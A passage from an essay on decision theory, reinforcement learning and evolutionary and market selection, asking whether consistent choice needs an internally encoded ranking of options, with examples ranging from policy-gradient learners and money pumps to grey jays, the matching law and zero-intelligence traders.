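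The last row of the table tests whether the learner's choices fit a score model. In a score model, the weight for AC equals the sum of the other two weights, because the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The fit is exact after one step and close after two, at 0.970 against 0.992. It then worsens because the factor *p*(1 − *p*) slows learning as a choice becomes nearly certain, and this happens soonest for A and C, the pair with the largest difference in payoff. In the long run the AC weight stays only about 0.7 above the others, whereas in a score model it would be twice as large as they are. No single set of scores therefore reproduces the learner's behaviour, even though the learner meets the strong form of stochastic transitivity throughout, choosing A over C more reliably than it makes either of its other choices.

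Choices can fit a score model exactly even when no scores are stored, so the absence of a misfit doesn't show that a chooser has scores. Suppose three populations of birds live on different islands, one with seeds A and B, one with B and C, and one with A and C. Each population starts evenly divided between birds that eat one seed and birds that eat the other, and seeds A, B and C have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio between two types grows at a constant rate equal to the difference between their payoffs, because the average payoff cancels out. After time *t* the three logarithms are *t*, *t* and 2*t*. These add up exactly as a score model requires, with scores of 3, 2 and 1 and a noise level *λ* of 1/*t* that falls over the generations. Yet the three populations have never met, and none of them contains a record of how good A is.

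For the learner with three weights, training on one pair doesn't affect its choices on another. If it practises AB and BC but never sees AC, its weight for AC stays at zero, and it chooses between A and C at random. If it kept one number per option instead, one average step on AB and one on BC, both from even odds, would raise its number for A by 0.25 and lower its number for C by 0.25, so it would choose A over C about 62% of the time the first time it saw the pair. Real learners may resemble either of these learners on pairs they haven't practised, and only experiments can show which.

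Chance can also make the weights disagree, because a real learner's steps vary around the average. If chance reverses only AB, the learner gets the transitive order B, A, C, which earns less reward but is still consistent. If chance reverses only AC, the learner gets a cycle. The large difference in payoff between A and C makes that reversal less likely, because the average step on that pair is larger relative to the chance variation.

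### Is reward already a scale of value?

The payoffs in this example rank the options before any learning begins. Someone who thinks consistent choice needs an encoded ordering could say that reward is the learner's version of that ordering.

Most models in neuroscience assume that people and animals learn a value for each action and choose by comparing values. Policy-gradient models skip that step and adjust the policy directly. In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) review behavioural and neural findings that they think these models explain more simply. Such a learner may retain little information about the rewards. In an example from Hayden and Niv's *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), a learner offered actions worth 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice may finish with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. The review's view is consistent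 with an experiment in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, where a REINFORCE-type learner fitted the behaviour of nine mice significantly better than a value learner with the same number of free parameters.

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that policy gradients do without values only when acting. To learn, they still need them. The evidence is in the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to change a policy's parameters *θ* in order to increase *J*, the total reward it can expect:

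$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[\,Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s,a)\,\big]$$

𝔼 stands for an average over the situations and actions that the policy leads to. *Q* is the action value, the total future reward expected after taking action *a* in situation *s* and then following the policy. REINFORCE uses the return, the total reward that actually followed the action, as an estimate of *Q* and stores no table of *Q* values. A single return may be higher or lower than *Q*, but the average over many returns approaches *Q*.

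Fox and Loewenstein point out that immediate reward is generally the wrong signal, which is a problem for a defender of the value-free reading who might say that the learner just responds to reward as a thermostat responds to heat. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* describes an animal that must perform several correct actions in a row to reach food. Suppose there are three actions, each takes 1 unit of effort, and the food is worth 10. The correct first action brings an immediate reward of −1, and so does a wrong one, so a learner that goes by immediate reward will never learn to tell them apart. If the rest goes well, the return after the correct first action is 10 − 3 = 7, and this return makes the action more probable. If a wrong first action happened to produce a crumb, immediate reward would even train the animal to repeat that action.

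Immediate reward is enough when each episode consists of a single choice, because that reward is the whole return. This is true of the learner with three pairs and of the animals in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, which make one decision per trial. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that the popularity of these one-step tasks in the laboratory has helped spread the idea that policy gradients use reward alone. Early work on the mathematical link between learning and evolution had a similar limitation. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) notes that this work mainly covered games in which actions determine payoffs but don't change the situation, although later models include such changes.

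According to Fox and Loewenstein, the values in REINFORCE are "volatile". The learner computes a return, uses it to adjust the policy and doesn't carry it over to the next episode. They say value-based learners do the reverse, keeping their values and working out a policy from them whenever they have to act. Nobody would call such a learner policy-free. On their account, both kinds of learner alternate between evaluating the current policy and improving it, and they differ in whether they keep the policy or the values.

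This also complicates the claim that policy gradients are simpler. A value-based learner can update after each step and discard the experience, while REINFORCE has to store a whole episode until the return is known. Some variants avoid this by keeping a running trace of recent situations and actions instead of a value. Fox and Loewenstein think their argument still applies to these variants, because a simple transformation of the trace would recover the value.

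In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) defines a common currency as a single continuous scale that ranks very different goods and measures how much better one is than another. He proposes that the brain may use this scale in the learning phase. Many theorists assume instead that the brain uses it at the moment of choice, in what Sripada calls the decision phase. Policy gradients adjust the weights up or down according to cumulative reward, which can be compared between episodes and between sources as different as food and safety. Cumulative reward therefore serves as a common currency, but only during learning, before the learner chooses.

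He also argues, less convincingly, that a policy that has become optimal conveys information about value because it indicates which actions maximise expected value. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the optimal policy plays each move a third of the time. But the second kitchen machine's table, which contains no scale, conveys the same sort of information to anyone who knows that an engineer copied it from the scoring machine.

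The argument from cumulative reward is harder to dismiss, because the size of the reward matters and not just its rank. Suppose A always yields 3, and a new option D yields 10 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. D yields 2.5 on average, so the average learning step favours A. If the learner's reward signal is instead the square of the yield, A gives 9 every time, and D gives 100 a quarter of the time, or 25 on average. The squared signal ranks the outcomes 10, 3 and 0 in the same order, but the learner comes to prefer D. Whenever results are uncertain, the ordering that a learner's choices settle into depends on a numerical scale for outcomes.

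Fox and Loewenstein and Sripada are right that learning involves a scale of outcomes, but it is a scale of results that have already happened. When A has just given a reward of 3, the learner needs a number for that result, but it doesn't need a number for B or C, or a comparison of the three. The learner can also store more than this without ranking the options. In actor-critic methods, a component called the critic learns how much reward to expect in each situation, and another called the actor holds the policy. Suppose the learner picks A or B at even odds, and the critic's value for the pair is 2.5. The learner can subtract 2.5 from each reward before updating. Picking A then gives (3 − 2.5) × 0.5 = 0.25, and picking B gives (2 − 2.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25, so the learner makes the average step every time. The stored number is the value of meeting the pair, and it doesn't favour either option.

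### Where the scale sits

Fox and Loewenstein write that a policy-gradient agent must represent action values as part of its learning. Whether this representation is an encoded ordering in the chooser depends on where the scale for ranking outcomes is located, and the answer differs for an evolving population, a learning animal and a trained network.

In natural selection, nothing represents the scale. The number of offspring appears in the replicator equation as a payoff, but no part of a bird or of the population measures that number and adjusts in response. The birds that take A become more common just by having more offspring. Natural selection also avoids the problem of immediate reward without storing a return. It acts on the number of offspring a bird has over its whole life, which already includes any benefit from passing up a crumb to reach a better meal later. A payoff can therefore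 be essential to the mathematics of a process even if no mechanism represents it.

An animal that learns is a different case, because its own body has to turn results into changes of habit. Something in it must respond more strongly to a large meal than to a small one, and must also make food, water, warmth and safety comparable if all of them are to strengthen habits. This signal is a physical state that tracks how good a result was, and altering it during learning would alter what the animal later chooses. By that standard, the animal does encode a scale. Fox and Loewenstein insist that the agent is the entire algorithm, including the part that updates the policy, which makes good sense here because the animal carries its update rule with it and keeps learning. But this scale rates results as they arrive. The animal may still have no stored value for each option to consult when it chooses,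 as Bennett and colleagues argue.

With an artificial network, the scale can be outside the chooser. A training program computes the rewards, adds them up into returns and changes the network's weights. Engineers usually then stop the updates and deploy a copy of the network without the training program. Fox and Loewenstein's wider notion of an agent covers the network and its trainer together, but the frozen copy chooses without the trainer. Its weights may keep some trace of the rewards. In the example with three pairs, the weight for AC is larger than the other two because the difference in payoff is larger. Training may also have built something like a value for each option inside a large network, but whether it did depends on the particular network and can't be inferred from the use of reward in training.

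A frozen network and a chooser that is still learning respond differently to a change in payoffs. Suppose that after ten steps the payoff for C becomes 3 and the payoff for A becomes 1. A frozen copy of the learner with three weights continues to choose A over C 94% of the time, however long the new payoffs last. A copy that is still learning comes to choose C more often, slowly at first because it rarely tries C.

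## When does selection favour consistent choice, and when does it not?

The learner with three weights became consistent only because the payoffs of A, B and C were already in order. Nothing in its training penalised inconsistency itself. Decision theorists have long argued that inconsistency is harmful in itself, because a trader can take money from anyone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If so, selection should tend to remove inconsistent choosers, but only some environments meet the conditions for this.

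### Money pumps

Changing one row of the fruit program left it with a cycle: mango over apple, apple over plum, and plum over mango. Suppose the program will also pay one coin to exchange a fruit for one that its table favours. It starts with a mango and ten coins. A trader offers a plum for the mango, then an apple for the plum, then a mango for the apple, and charges a coin each time. The program accepts all three offers. It now has a mango again but only seven coins, and the trader can repeat the same offers.

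Decision theorists call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a new professor who pays a dean $20 for each of three contract changes and ends up with the contract he was first offered and $60 less.

A chooser with the same cycle can escape if it knows all the offers in advance. It can foresee that if it accepts the second offer and takes the apple, it will then pay for the mango and end up with a mango and seven coins. It would rather keep the plum and nine coins, so it stops there. Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence of offers. The trader first asks for a coin to go away and leave the chooser with its mango. If the chooser refuses, the trader offers a free swap for an apple, and if the chooser refuses that too, a free swap for a plum. The chooser reasons backwards. At the last step it would take the plum, so the second step is a choice between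 an apple and a plum, and it would take the apple. The first step is then a choice between an apple and a mango with one coin less. The chooser prefers mangoes to apples by more than a coin, so it pays, although it could have kept the mango for nothing by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson uses this to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. He explicitly does not assume that anyone is likely to meet such a trader, or that cyclic preferences tend to have bad effects. A claim about which choosers survive therefore needs further premises.

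### From exploitable to extinct

Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) defines a selection theorem as any result about which kinds of agent a selection process tends to produce, whether the process is natural selection, competition for profit or the training of a program. His companion post, *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), explains how the money pump and related results could become selection theorems. The existing results typically show that an inconsistent strategy is worse than some other available strategy. If the better strategy appears among the variants and selection can find it, it should replace the worse one.

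The argument needs a resource like money, which the chooser can lose a little at a time and which helps it survive. *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) adds that the resource must be measurable and interchangeable, and that the chooser's actions must work like bets that use up some of it and may return some. Coins in a market fit this description. Reproductive fitness fits it less well, because it isn't a physical quantity that an animal can hold and spend. The pump would have to drain a bird's food or energy instead, and a small loss of either may not change how many chicks it raises.

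Selection favours consistent choice only if inconsistent choosers also meet trades that exploit them. Suppose a consistent type and an inconsistent type each earn ten coins a day and leave offspring in proportion to what they keep, but the inconsistent type loses three coins whenever it meets a trader. If traders come every day, an inconsistent type that starts as half the population falls below 3% in ten generations. If each chooser meets a trader on one day in a thousand, the inconsistent type still makes up 49.9% after ten generations. In that case, an advantage of a hundredth of a coin a day from elsewhere would be enough to make the inconsistent type spread.

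Variation is the easiest condition to meet in the fruit example because changing any one of the three entries ends the cycle. With many options, a chooser may need several changes at once, and making only some of them may bring no improvement.

Even where all these conditions hold, the pump favours no particular ranking. A chooser that always takes the worse fruit would escape it, because its choices are consistent. Suppose mangoes, apples and plums are worth 3, 2 and 1 to the chooser's survival, and each pair comes up equally often. Always taking the better fruit yields 2.67 on average, choosing in a cycle yields 2, and always taking the worse fruit yields 1.33. Without a trader, selection therefore removes the consistent chooser of worse fruit before the cyclic one.

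### Picking a ranking before knowing what is good

Consistent choice can be an advantage even when nobody exploits inconsistency and the chooser doesn't know which options are good. Gossner and Kuzmics (2015), in *Preferences under Ignorance*, reached this result from a puzzle about shoppers. Households buy fairly consistently, but their tastes differ widely. If what they buy affects their fitness, selection should have removed the worse tastes. If their purchases don't affect fitness, there seems to be no reason for their tastes to be consistent.

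In the model, a decision maker first picks a whole choice rule, which lists what she will accept from every possible set of options. The rule can be a ranking, a cycle or anything else, and if it accepts several options she gets one of them at random. Nature then assigns gains to the options in a way that gives every option the same prospects. The decision maker learns only how much her rule earns on average. She can keep that, or switch to a fallback whose value she now sees. She picks the rule *R* that maximises

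$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{u(g_p(R)),\,u(g')\}\big]$$

where *g*ₚ(*R*) is the rule's average gain when sets of options come up with frequencies *p*, *g*′ is the fallback and *u* is her utility for gains.

Suppose one of A, B and C is worth 9 and the others are worth nothing, and each pair comes up equally often. A chooser who ranks A first, B second and C third takes A two-thirds of the time, B one-third of the time and C never. A cyclic chooser takes each a third of the time.

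| Rule | Earns if A is the good one | If B is | If C is | Average | Average with a fallback of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4.67 |
| Cycle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Coin toss for each pair | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Every rule yields the same average gain, because the decision maker knows nothing about the options. But a ranking concentrates its choices on a few options, so it does very well or very badly, and the fallback protects her from the bad cases. Gossner and Kuzmics prove that this holds generally. How often any rule picks each option is an average of how often various strict rankings would pick it, so rules that aren't strict rankings carry less risk. If the decision maker isn't too averse to risk, and the fallback could take any value in the range of possible gains, every optimal rule is a strict ranking. If the sets on offer are also symmetric across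 the options, every strict ranking is optimal, which would explain why consistent shoppers choose differently from one another.

A very cautious decision maker does better without a ranking. Suppose the fallback is worth only 1, and she values gains by their logarithm, so each doubling matters equally. The ranking now gives her equal chances of 6, 3 and 1, while the cycle guarantees 3. She prefers the cycle, because 3 × 3 × 3 is more than 6 × 3 × 1. Gossner and Kuzmics show that raising the stakes has the same effect as raising her aversion to risk, so the case for consistency is strongest when little is at stake.

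How often each set of options appears can matter as much as which option is likely to be good. In one example, an option appears so often that a chooser who ranks it first always earns something and never needs a low fallback. A chooser who ranks it last would earn almost nothing if that option is the good one, so takes the fallback in that case. As a result, ranking the option last can earn slightly more on average than ranking it first, even if it is slightly more likely than the others to be good.

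The fallback can be another person's rule instead of a sum of money. Gossner and Kuzmics describe two friends on a diet who don't know which foods will help them, and who agree that the less successful will copy the other's rule. In the example with A, B and C, if the friends each pick a ranking at random, the more successful one earns 4.33 on average, whereas if both choose in a cycle, they earn 3 each and learn nothing by comparing results. A population with many different rankings can benefit in the same way, because some members will do very well and their rankings can spread through reproduction.

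In the model that Gossner and Kuzmics published in the *International Economic Review* in 2019, selection can favour consistent choice even when nobody exploits inconsistent choosers. But the model gives no reason to expect selection to put a ranking inside the chooser, because a choice rule is a list of what to accept from each set, and the fruit program's table is such a list.

### Can a chooser avoid losses without a complete ranking?

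Some writers claim much more than that cycles lead to losses. According to Arbital's online reference article *Utility function*, a chooser whose behaviour fits no consistent utility function must be using a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative. Thornley (2023) replies in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* that no theorem has this conclusion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, which is also often cited, does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

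Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. Someone may be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album. She may still be unable to rank them if a dollar is added to the egg, whereas if she found them equally good, the extra dollar would make her prefer the egg. She could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they lose her a dollar.

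She can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone. Thornley argues that this policy makes her immune to every money pump for incomplete preferences. The policy also never requires her to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming and she can reason backwards from them.

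Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any state of the world to any other, and never loses money on a round trip. If it would pay to move from state A to state B, and from B to C, it must demand payment to return from C to A, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it rules out only cycles. Shah agrees that it assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move.

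Wentworth describes a related exception. He argues that a strategy with internal state may be equivalent to a committee of utility maximisers, rather than a single one, if nobody can bet on that state. Suppose one member of a committee wants the egg and another wants the album, and the committee trades only when nobody objects. It keeps whichever it has, so its choice between the same two options can vary, but no sequence of trades can leave it worse off. DragonGod, who reviewed Wentworth's post, thinks that theorems assuming complete, fixed preferences that don't depend on the past describe few real agents.

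These replies weaken the money-pump argument, but they protect a chooser only from losses by its own standards. Selection depends instead on how many descendants an animal leaves. If animals that take the egg leave more descendants than those that take the album, selection favours taking the egg, whether or not the animals can compare the two. Selection can therefore remove a gap in a ranking unless the options make little difference to survival or selection is too weak to act on the difference.

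Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs another objection, which Shah had raised earlier. Because of the triviality problem, even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximises some utility function, so Shah concludes that coherence doesn't make something goal-directed in the usual sense.

Grace accepts the logic but thinks it doesn't consider which preferences are likely to develop. A creature that already has something like preferences is unlikely to become consistent by coming to prefer the exact sequence of movements it has made. It's more likely to end up with a more consistent version of the preferences it had before. She gives the example of an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings.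 An observer could invent a preference that fits these choices. But if the program was trying to save money and get a good membership, it has wasted money by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change.

Grace describes three ways that pressure towards consistency could act. The chooser could reform itself, the process that produces it could favour more consistent versions, or consistent choosers could win in competition. She concentrates on self-reform and expects the other two to be similar. But self-reform requires preferences inside the chooser that can conflict, while selection and competition can act on a lookup table. Selection and competition also avoid the triviality problem, because what counts as a good result no longer depends on which utility function an observer attributes to the chooser. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that hundreds of thousands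 of years haven't been enough to make humans consistent.

### Food that will soon disappear

Selection can favour inconsistent choice, as well as fail to remove it. *Violations of Transitivity under Fitness Maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007) and *Natural Selection Can Favour 'Irrational' Behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) model animals whose current options carry information about the future. The best strategy for such an animal can violate transitivity. It can also violate independence, by choosing an option from a set but not from a subset that still contains it.

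In a simplified example, an animal finds some of three possible foods and will find nothing else that day. The foods differ in how long they take to eat and how long they stay available.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Minutes it stays available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the animal finds A and B, it can eat only one, because whichever it leaves will be gone in four minutes. It should take A. If it finds B and C, it can also eat only one, and should take B. But if it finds A and C, it should start with C. A is still there two minutes later, so the animal can eat both and get 4 units of energy instead of 3. An observer who records the first food taken sees the animal choose A over B, B over C and C over A. If all three foods are there, the best first choice is again C, even though the animal takes B when only B and C are there.

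The animal's choices fit an ordering again if its options are redescribed as meals. The ranking is then "C and then A", "A alone", "B alone", "C alone", which is the order of total energy. This ranking can be tested because "A alone" and "B alone" each appear in more than one choice, so an animal could fail by taking B when it could have had A.

However, selection could produce these choices without the animal representing meals, because a fixed instruction for each combination of foods would be enough. In a laboratory where the experimenter removes the other food after every choice, an animal with such instructions would still take C over A and get 1 unit of energy instead of 3. An animal that compared meals, and noticed that the other food was always removed, would switch to A. Such an experiment could therefore help distinguish fixed instructions from a comparison of meals.

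### Grey jays

Redescription is harder to justify for some real birds. In *Intransitive Preferences in Hoarding Gray Jays*, Waite (2001) offered jays different numbers of raisins at different depths inside a tube. The jays preferred one raisin near the entrance to two further in, and two to three further in still, but they did not prefer the one raisin to the three, as transitivity would require.

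A simple rule would produce a cycle like this: take the nearer food unless the farther pile has at least two more raisins. Gustafsson gives a human example with the same structure. Someone can't taste the difference one lump of sugar makes to her coffee but can taste the difference two make. She prefers one lump to two and two to three, to keep her sugar down, but she prefers three to one for the taste.

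If an observer treated "one raisin when the alternative is two" and "one raisin when the alternative is three" as different options, each would appear in only one pair, and no result could count against consistency. Hunger would be a better basis for distinguishing options. If the jays were hungrier in some comparisons than in others, "a raisin when hungry" would be an option that recurs, and an experimenter could test this explanation by controlling how much the birds had eaten. The cycle is evidence that selection has not eliminated a rule that fits no ranking of these foods, but not that selection favoured the cycle. The rule may work well enough in a forest, where jays don't face a planned series of trades.

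### Payoffs that run in a circle

In rock-paper-scissors, no move is best against every other. Give a win 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and suppose half of a population plays rock, 30% plays paper and 20% plays scissors. Paper scores 0.3 on average, rock −0.1 and scissors −0.2. Paper therefore spreads, which lets scissors do better, and as scissors spreads, rock does better again. *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game and the Evolution of Alternative Male Strategies* (Sinervo and Lively, 1996) reports a cycle of this kind among side-blotched lizards, whose males compete for mates in three ways, each of which can beat one of the others.

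The lizards' cycle is in the population, not in any one animal's choices, but reinforcement can also produce a cycle in a single learner's choices. Suppose a learner is offered two of the three moves in rock-paper-scissors, and its opponent gets the one it doesn't pick. Winning earns 1 and losing earns 0, so the payoffs differ by 1 in every pair. If the learner has a separate weight for each pair, as in the earlier policy-gradient example, then after ten average steps it picks the winning move 87% of the time in all three pairs. It has learned to prefer paper to rock, scissors to paper and rock to scissors. Always following this cycle wins all three contests, while following a strict ranking of the moves wins at most two.

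The observer can restore an ordering by describing the options as "the winning move" and "the losing move". These descriptions apply in every contest, and a learner that sometimes picked the losing move would fail the test. But nothing in the three weights corresponds to "winning". The learner cannot work out what to do with a fourth move, whereas a chooser that could tell which of two moves wins would need no further training to handle it.

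### The matching law

A learner can also settle on a stable habit that brings less reward than another would. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein reported that pigeons pecking at two keys divided their pecks in about the same proportion as the food they got from each, a pattern called the matching law. If 80% of the food comes from one key, the pigeon gives that key about 80% of its pecks, so both keys yield about the same amount of food per peck.

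In *Operant Matching Is a Generic Outcome of Synaptic Plasticity*, Loewenstein and Seung (2006) explained how a brain could arrive at matching. In their models, connections between neurons change according to how much reward and neural activity vary together. On average, the changes stop when the animal gets the same reward per choice from both options, which is what the matching law describes.

Moving towards whichever option yields more leads to the best result if each option has a fixed payoff. If one option always yields 3 and another always yields 2, their payoffs never become equal, so the animal moves towards taking only the better one. This can fail when the animal's own choices change the payoffs. Suppose patch B always yields 2 units of food per visit, while patch A yields 6 − 5*x*, where *x* is the share of recent visits that went to A. Patch A yields less the more often the animal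 visits it, because it has less time to recover.

| Share of visits to A | Yield per visit to A | Yield per visit to B | Average yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 80% | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

The animal would do best by visiting A 40% of the time. At that rate, though, a visit to A yields twice as much food as a visit to B, so reinforcement increases visits to A until A's yield per visit falls to B's, which happens when 80% of visits are to A. The animal then gets 80% of its food from A, in line with the matching law, and averages 2 units per visit, the same as if it never visited A.

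The learner treats immediate reward as the whole return. Each visit to A also reduces the food that later visits to A will yield, but this loss doesn't count against the choice that caused it. A policy-gradient learner that credited each visit with its effect on later food would instead tend towards 40%.

Whether the matching animal counts as consistent depends on what the observer takes it to be choosing between. If the options are single visits, its choices fit a ranking by immediate yield, because it always shifts towards the patch that currently yields more. But if the options are long-run habits, it abandons a habit worth 2.8 for one worth 2. Treating the options as single visits therefore restores an ordering, but not one that tracks how much food the animal gets overall.

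## Does competition in markets make survivors behave like maximisers?

The money-pump argument seems to apply well to markets, since firms have money to lose and rivals who look for trades that exploit their mistakes. Some economists have used selection by profit and loss to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit, even though few managers could describe the calculations involved.

### Alchian and Friedman

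Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, pointed out that when the future is uncertain, every action has a range of possible results. If one action has a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of loss, "maximise profit" doesn't tell a manager which to take. Alchian therefore looked at what happens to firms instead of what they aim for. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever the reasoning behind their actions.

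Armen Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are those who happened to pick that road, though they look as if they had planned ahead.

By the same reasoning, an industry can respond to a change even if no firm in it does. Suppose wages rise, and every manager tells an interviewer that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that already used less labour now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls.

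Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953. We accept that his expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the geometry, because he wouldn't be an expert unless he got much the same results as someone who did know it. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their goods, and had worked out how to maximise their expected returns. They might actually act from habit or even by chance, but a firm prospers and can expand if its behaviour happens to match a maximiser's, and loses resources if it doesn't.

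In Alchian's account, a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the maximum possible, and it can make one by doing better than its actual competitors, however badly they perform. *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's article, reports that both evolutionary economists and defenders of maximisation now admire the article.

Long survival is weak evidence that a firm follows a good decision rule. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may have survived by luck, and we can't judge how likely that is without knowing how many firms started out.

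### Winter's objection

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that selection acts on rules, so it works only if the rules last. This is a problem for Friedman's suggestion that a firm's behaviour could be due to chance. Suppose a firm's capital grows by 10% in a year when it sets a good price and shrinks by 10% in a year when it sets a bad one. If half the firms always set good prices and the other half always set bad ones, the first half will own 88% of the capital after ten years. But if every firm tosses a coin for its price each year, lucky firms grow large and then toss the coin again, so on average half of the industry's capital still belongs to firms that set bad prices that year.

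Selection also can't favour a profitable rule until some firm uses it. If firms have tried rules that earn 4% and 7%, but not one that would earn 10%, the 7% rule takes over. Alchian made a similar point about firms that improve by trial and error. He compared them to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of one rock but might have to climb down again to reach the top of the mound.

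A rule that has beaten all its rivals has succeeded only in the conditions that firms have met so far. Suppose one firm calculates the most profitable price, while another always adds 20% to its costs. As long as 20% is the best markup, they earn the same and selection favours neither. If demand changes and the best markup becomes 35%, only the firm that calculates will adjust. Winter later developed his view of firms with Richard Nelson in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), where firms follow decision rules and search for better ones, and the most profitable firms tend to drive out the others.

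### Random buyers

A market can look orderly without any selection among its participants. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that demand falls as prices rise even if buyers choose at random, because higher prices put the largest purchases out of reach. Suppose each buyer has 100 to spend on rice and beans, and is equally likely to pick any point on the budget line, which is the set of all ways to spend exactly that amount. When rice costs 1 a kilo, buyers can afford anything from 0 to 100 kilos, so they buy 50 on average. When it costs 2, they can afford at most 50 kilos, so they buy 25 on average.

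Buyers' average purchases can also fit a single utility function when some of the individual buyers' purchases do not. Suppose rice costs 1 and beans cost 2 in one week, and the prices are swapped the next. One random buyer in nine will violate GARP, the test of whether purchases fit a single utility function. The average purchase is 50 kilos of rice and 25 of beans in the first week, and 25 of rice and 50 of beans in the second. The kitchen machine that spends half its budget on each food would buy exactly these amounts, so they maximise rice times beans, although no buyer has compared two bundles. In a review of later work on random traders, Ladley describes Becker's market as creating "system-level rationality".

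Constraints alone make Becker's buyers purchase less rice when its price rises. No buyer leaves the market or changes a habit because of a bad result, so there is no selection. An observer could distinguish constraints from selection by timing the response to a new price. Selection takes time to change an industry, whereas these buyers cut their purchases on the first day of the higher price.

### Zero-intelligence traders

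Gode and Sunder (1993) put random choosers into a double auction, where buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls that the work grew out of a course on program trading. Six buyers and six sellers traded units of a good. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, and each seller had a private cost. Students traded in one market, and in another a single line of code replaced each student. The programs that sold asked a random price between their cost and $200, and those that bought bid a random amount between zero and their value. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory and did not learn.

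The students achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, a measure economists call allocative efficiency. The random programs did virtually as well. Sunder and Gode suspected a fault in the software and spent months looking for one. When they let the programs make trades at a loss, prices varied much more widely and efficiency fell.

A smaller market shows why the limit on losses matters. Two buyers value a unit at 120 and 60, and two sellers have costs of 40 and 100. The maximum gain is 80, from a single trade between the 120 buyer and the 40 seller. Without the limit, programs that bid and ask anywhere between 0 and 200 will eventually trade both units. The total gain is then 120 + 60 − 40 − 100 = 40, or half the maximum, whoever trades with whom.

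With the limit, the 60 buyer can never buy from the 100 seller. The 120 buyer often bids more than the 60 buyer can, and the 40 seller often asks for less than the 100 seller can. If the auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask whenever they cross, the right pair trades first about 90% of the time, and efficiency averages about 95%. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's results but finds that they depend crucially on an assumption about the market's rules that earlier work had overlooked.

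Gode and Sunder described the limit on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes, and concluded that efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, disagree. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because he doesn't know what it is worth to her. They conclude that the limit describes the traders, who refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. Sunder accepts that this is a weak form of individual rationality, but considers it almost indistinguishable from a budget constraint.

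Gjerstad and Shachat's argument is the stronger one, and it bears on whether the programs contain a ranking. Each program holds a number, its value or cost, and changing that number changes which trades it will make. The program therefore encodes a very coarse ordering that separates acceptable trades from losing ones. But it doesn't rank the acceptable trades, since a buyer with a value of 120 is as likely to bid 110 as 50.

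The random programs did less well on prices than on efficiency. Gode and Sunder reported that prices converged towards equilibrium, where buyers want as many units as sellers offer. But Gjerstad and Shachat found that the standard deviation of prices within a trading period was typically 8.53 for the random programs, against 1.70 for people. It was 1.74 for programs that used past bids and asks to estimate which offers would succeed and chose the offer with the highest expected profit.

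Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that even the average price among random traders can differ from equilibrium, by a predictable amount, when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose many sellers have a cost of 50 and a few buyers have a value of 150. Sellers who wanted the business would undercut one another until the price was close to 50. Random sellers ask anything from 50 to 200, so almost every trade takes place above 50. If buyers and sellers meet in random pairs and split the difference between bid and ask, the average price is 100. Cliff (2008) reports that traders he developed, which learn from events in the market, succeeded where the random ones had failed. Limits on losses can therefore account for much of a market's efficiency, but accurate prices may also require traders that learn.

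### The Kelly rule

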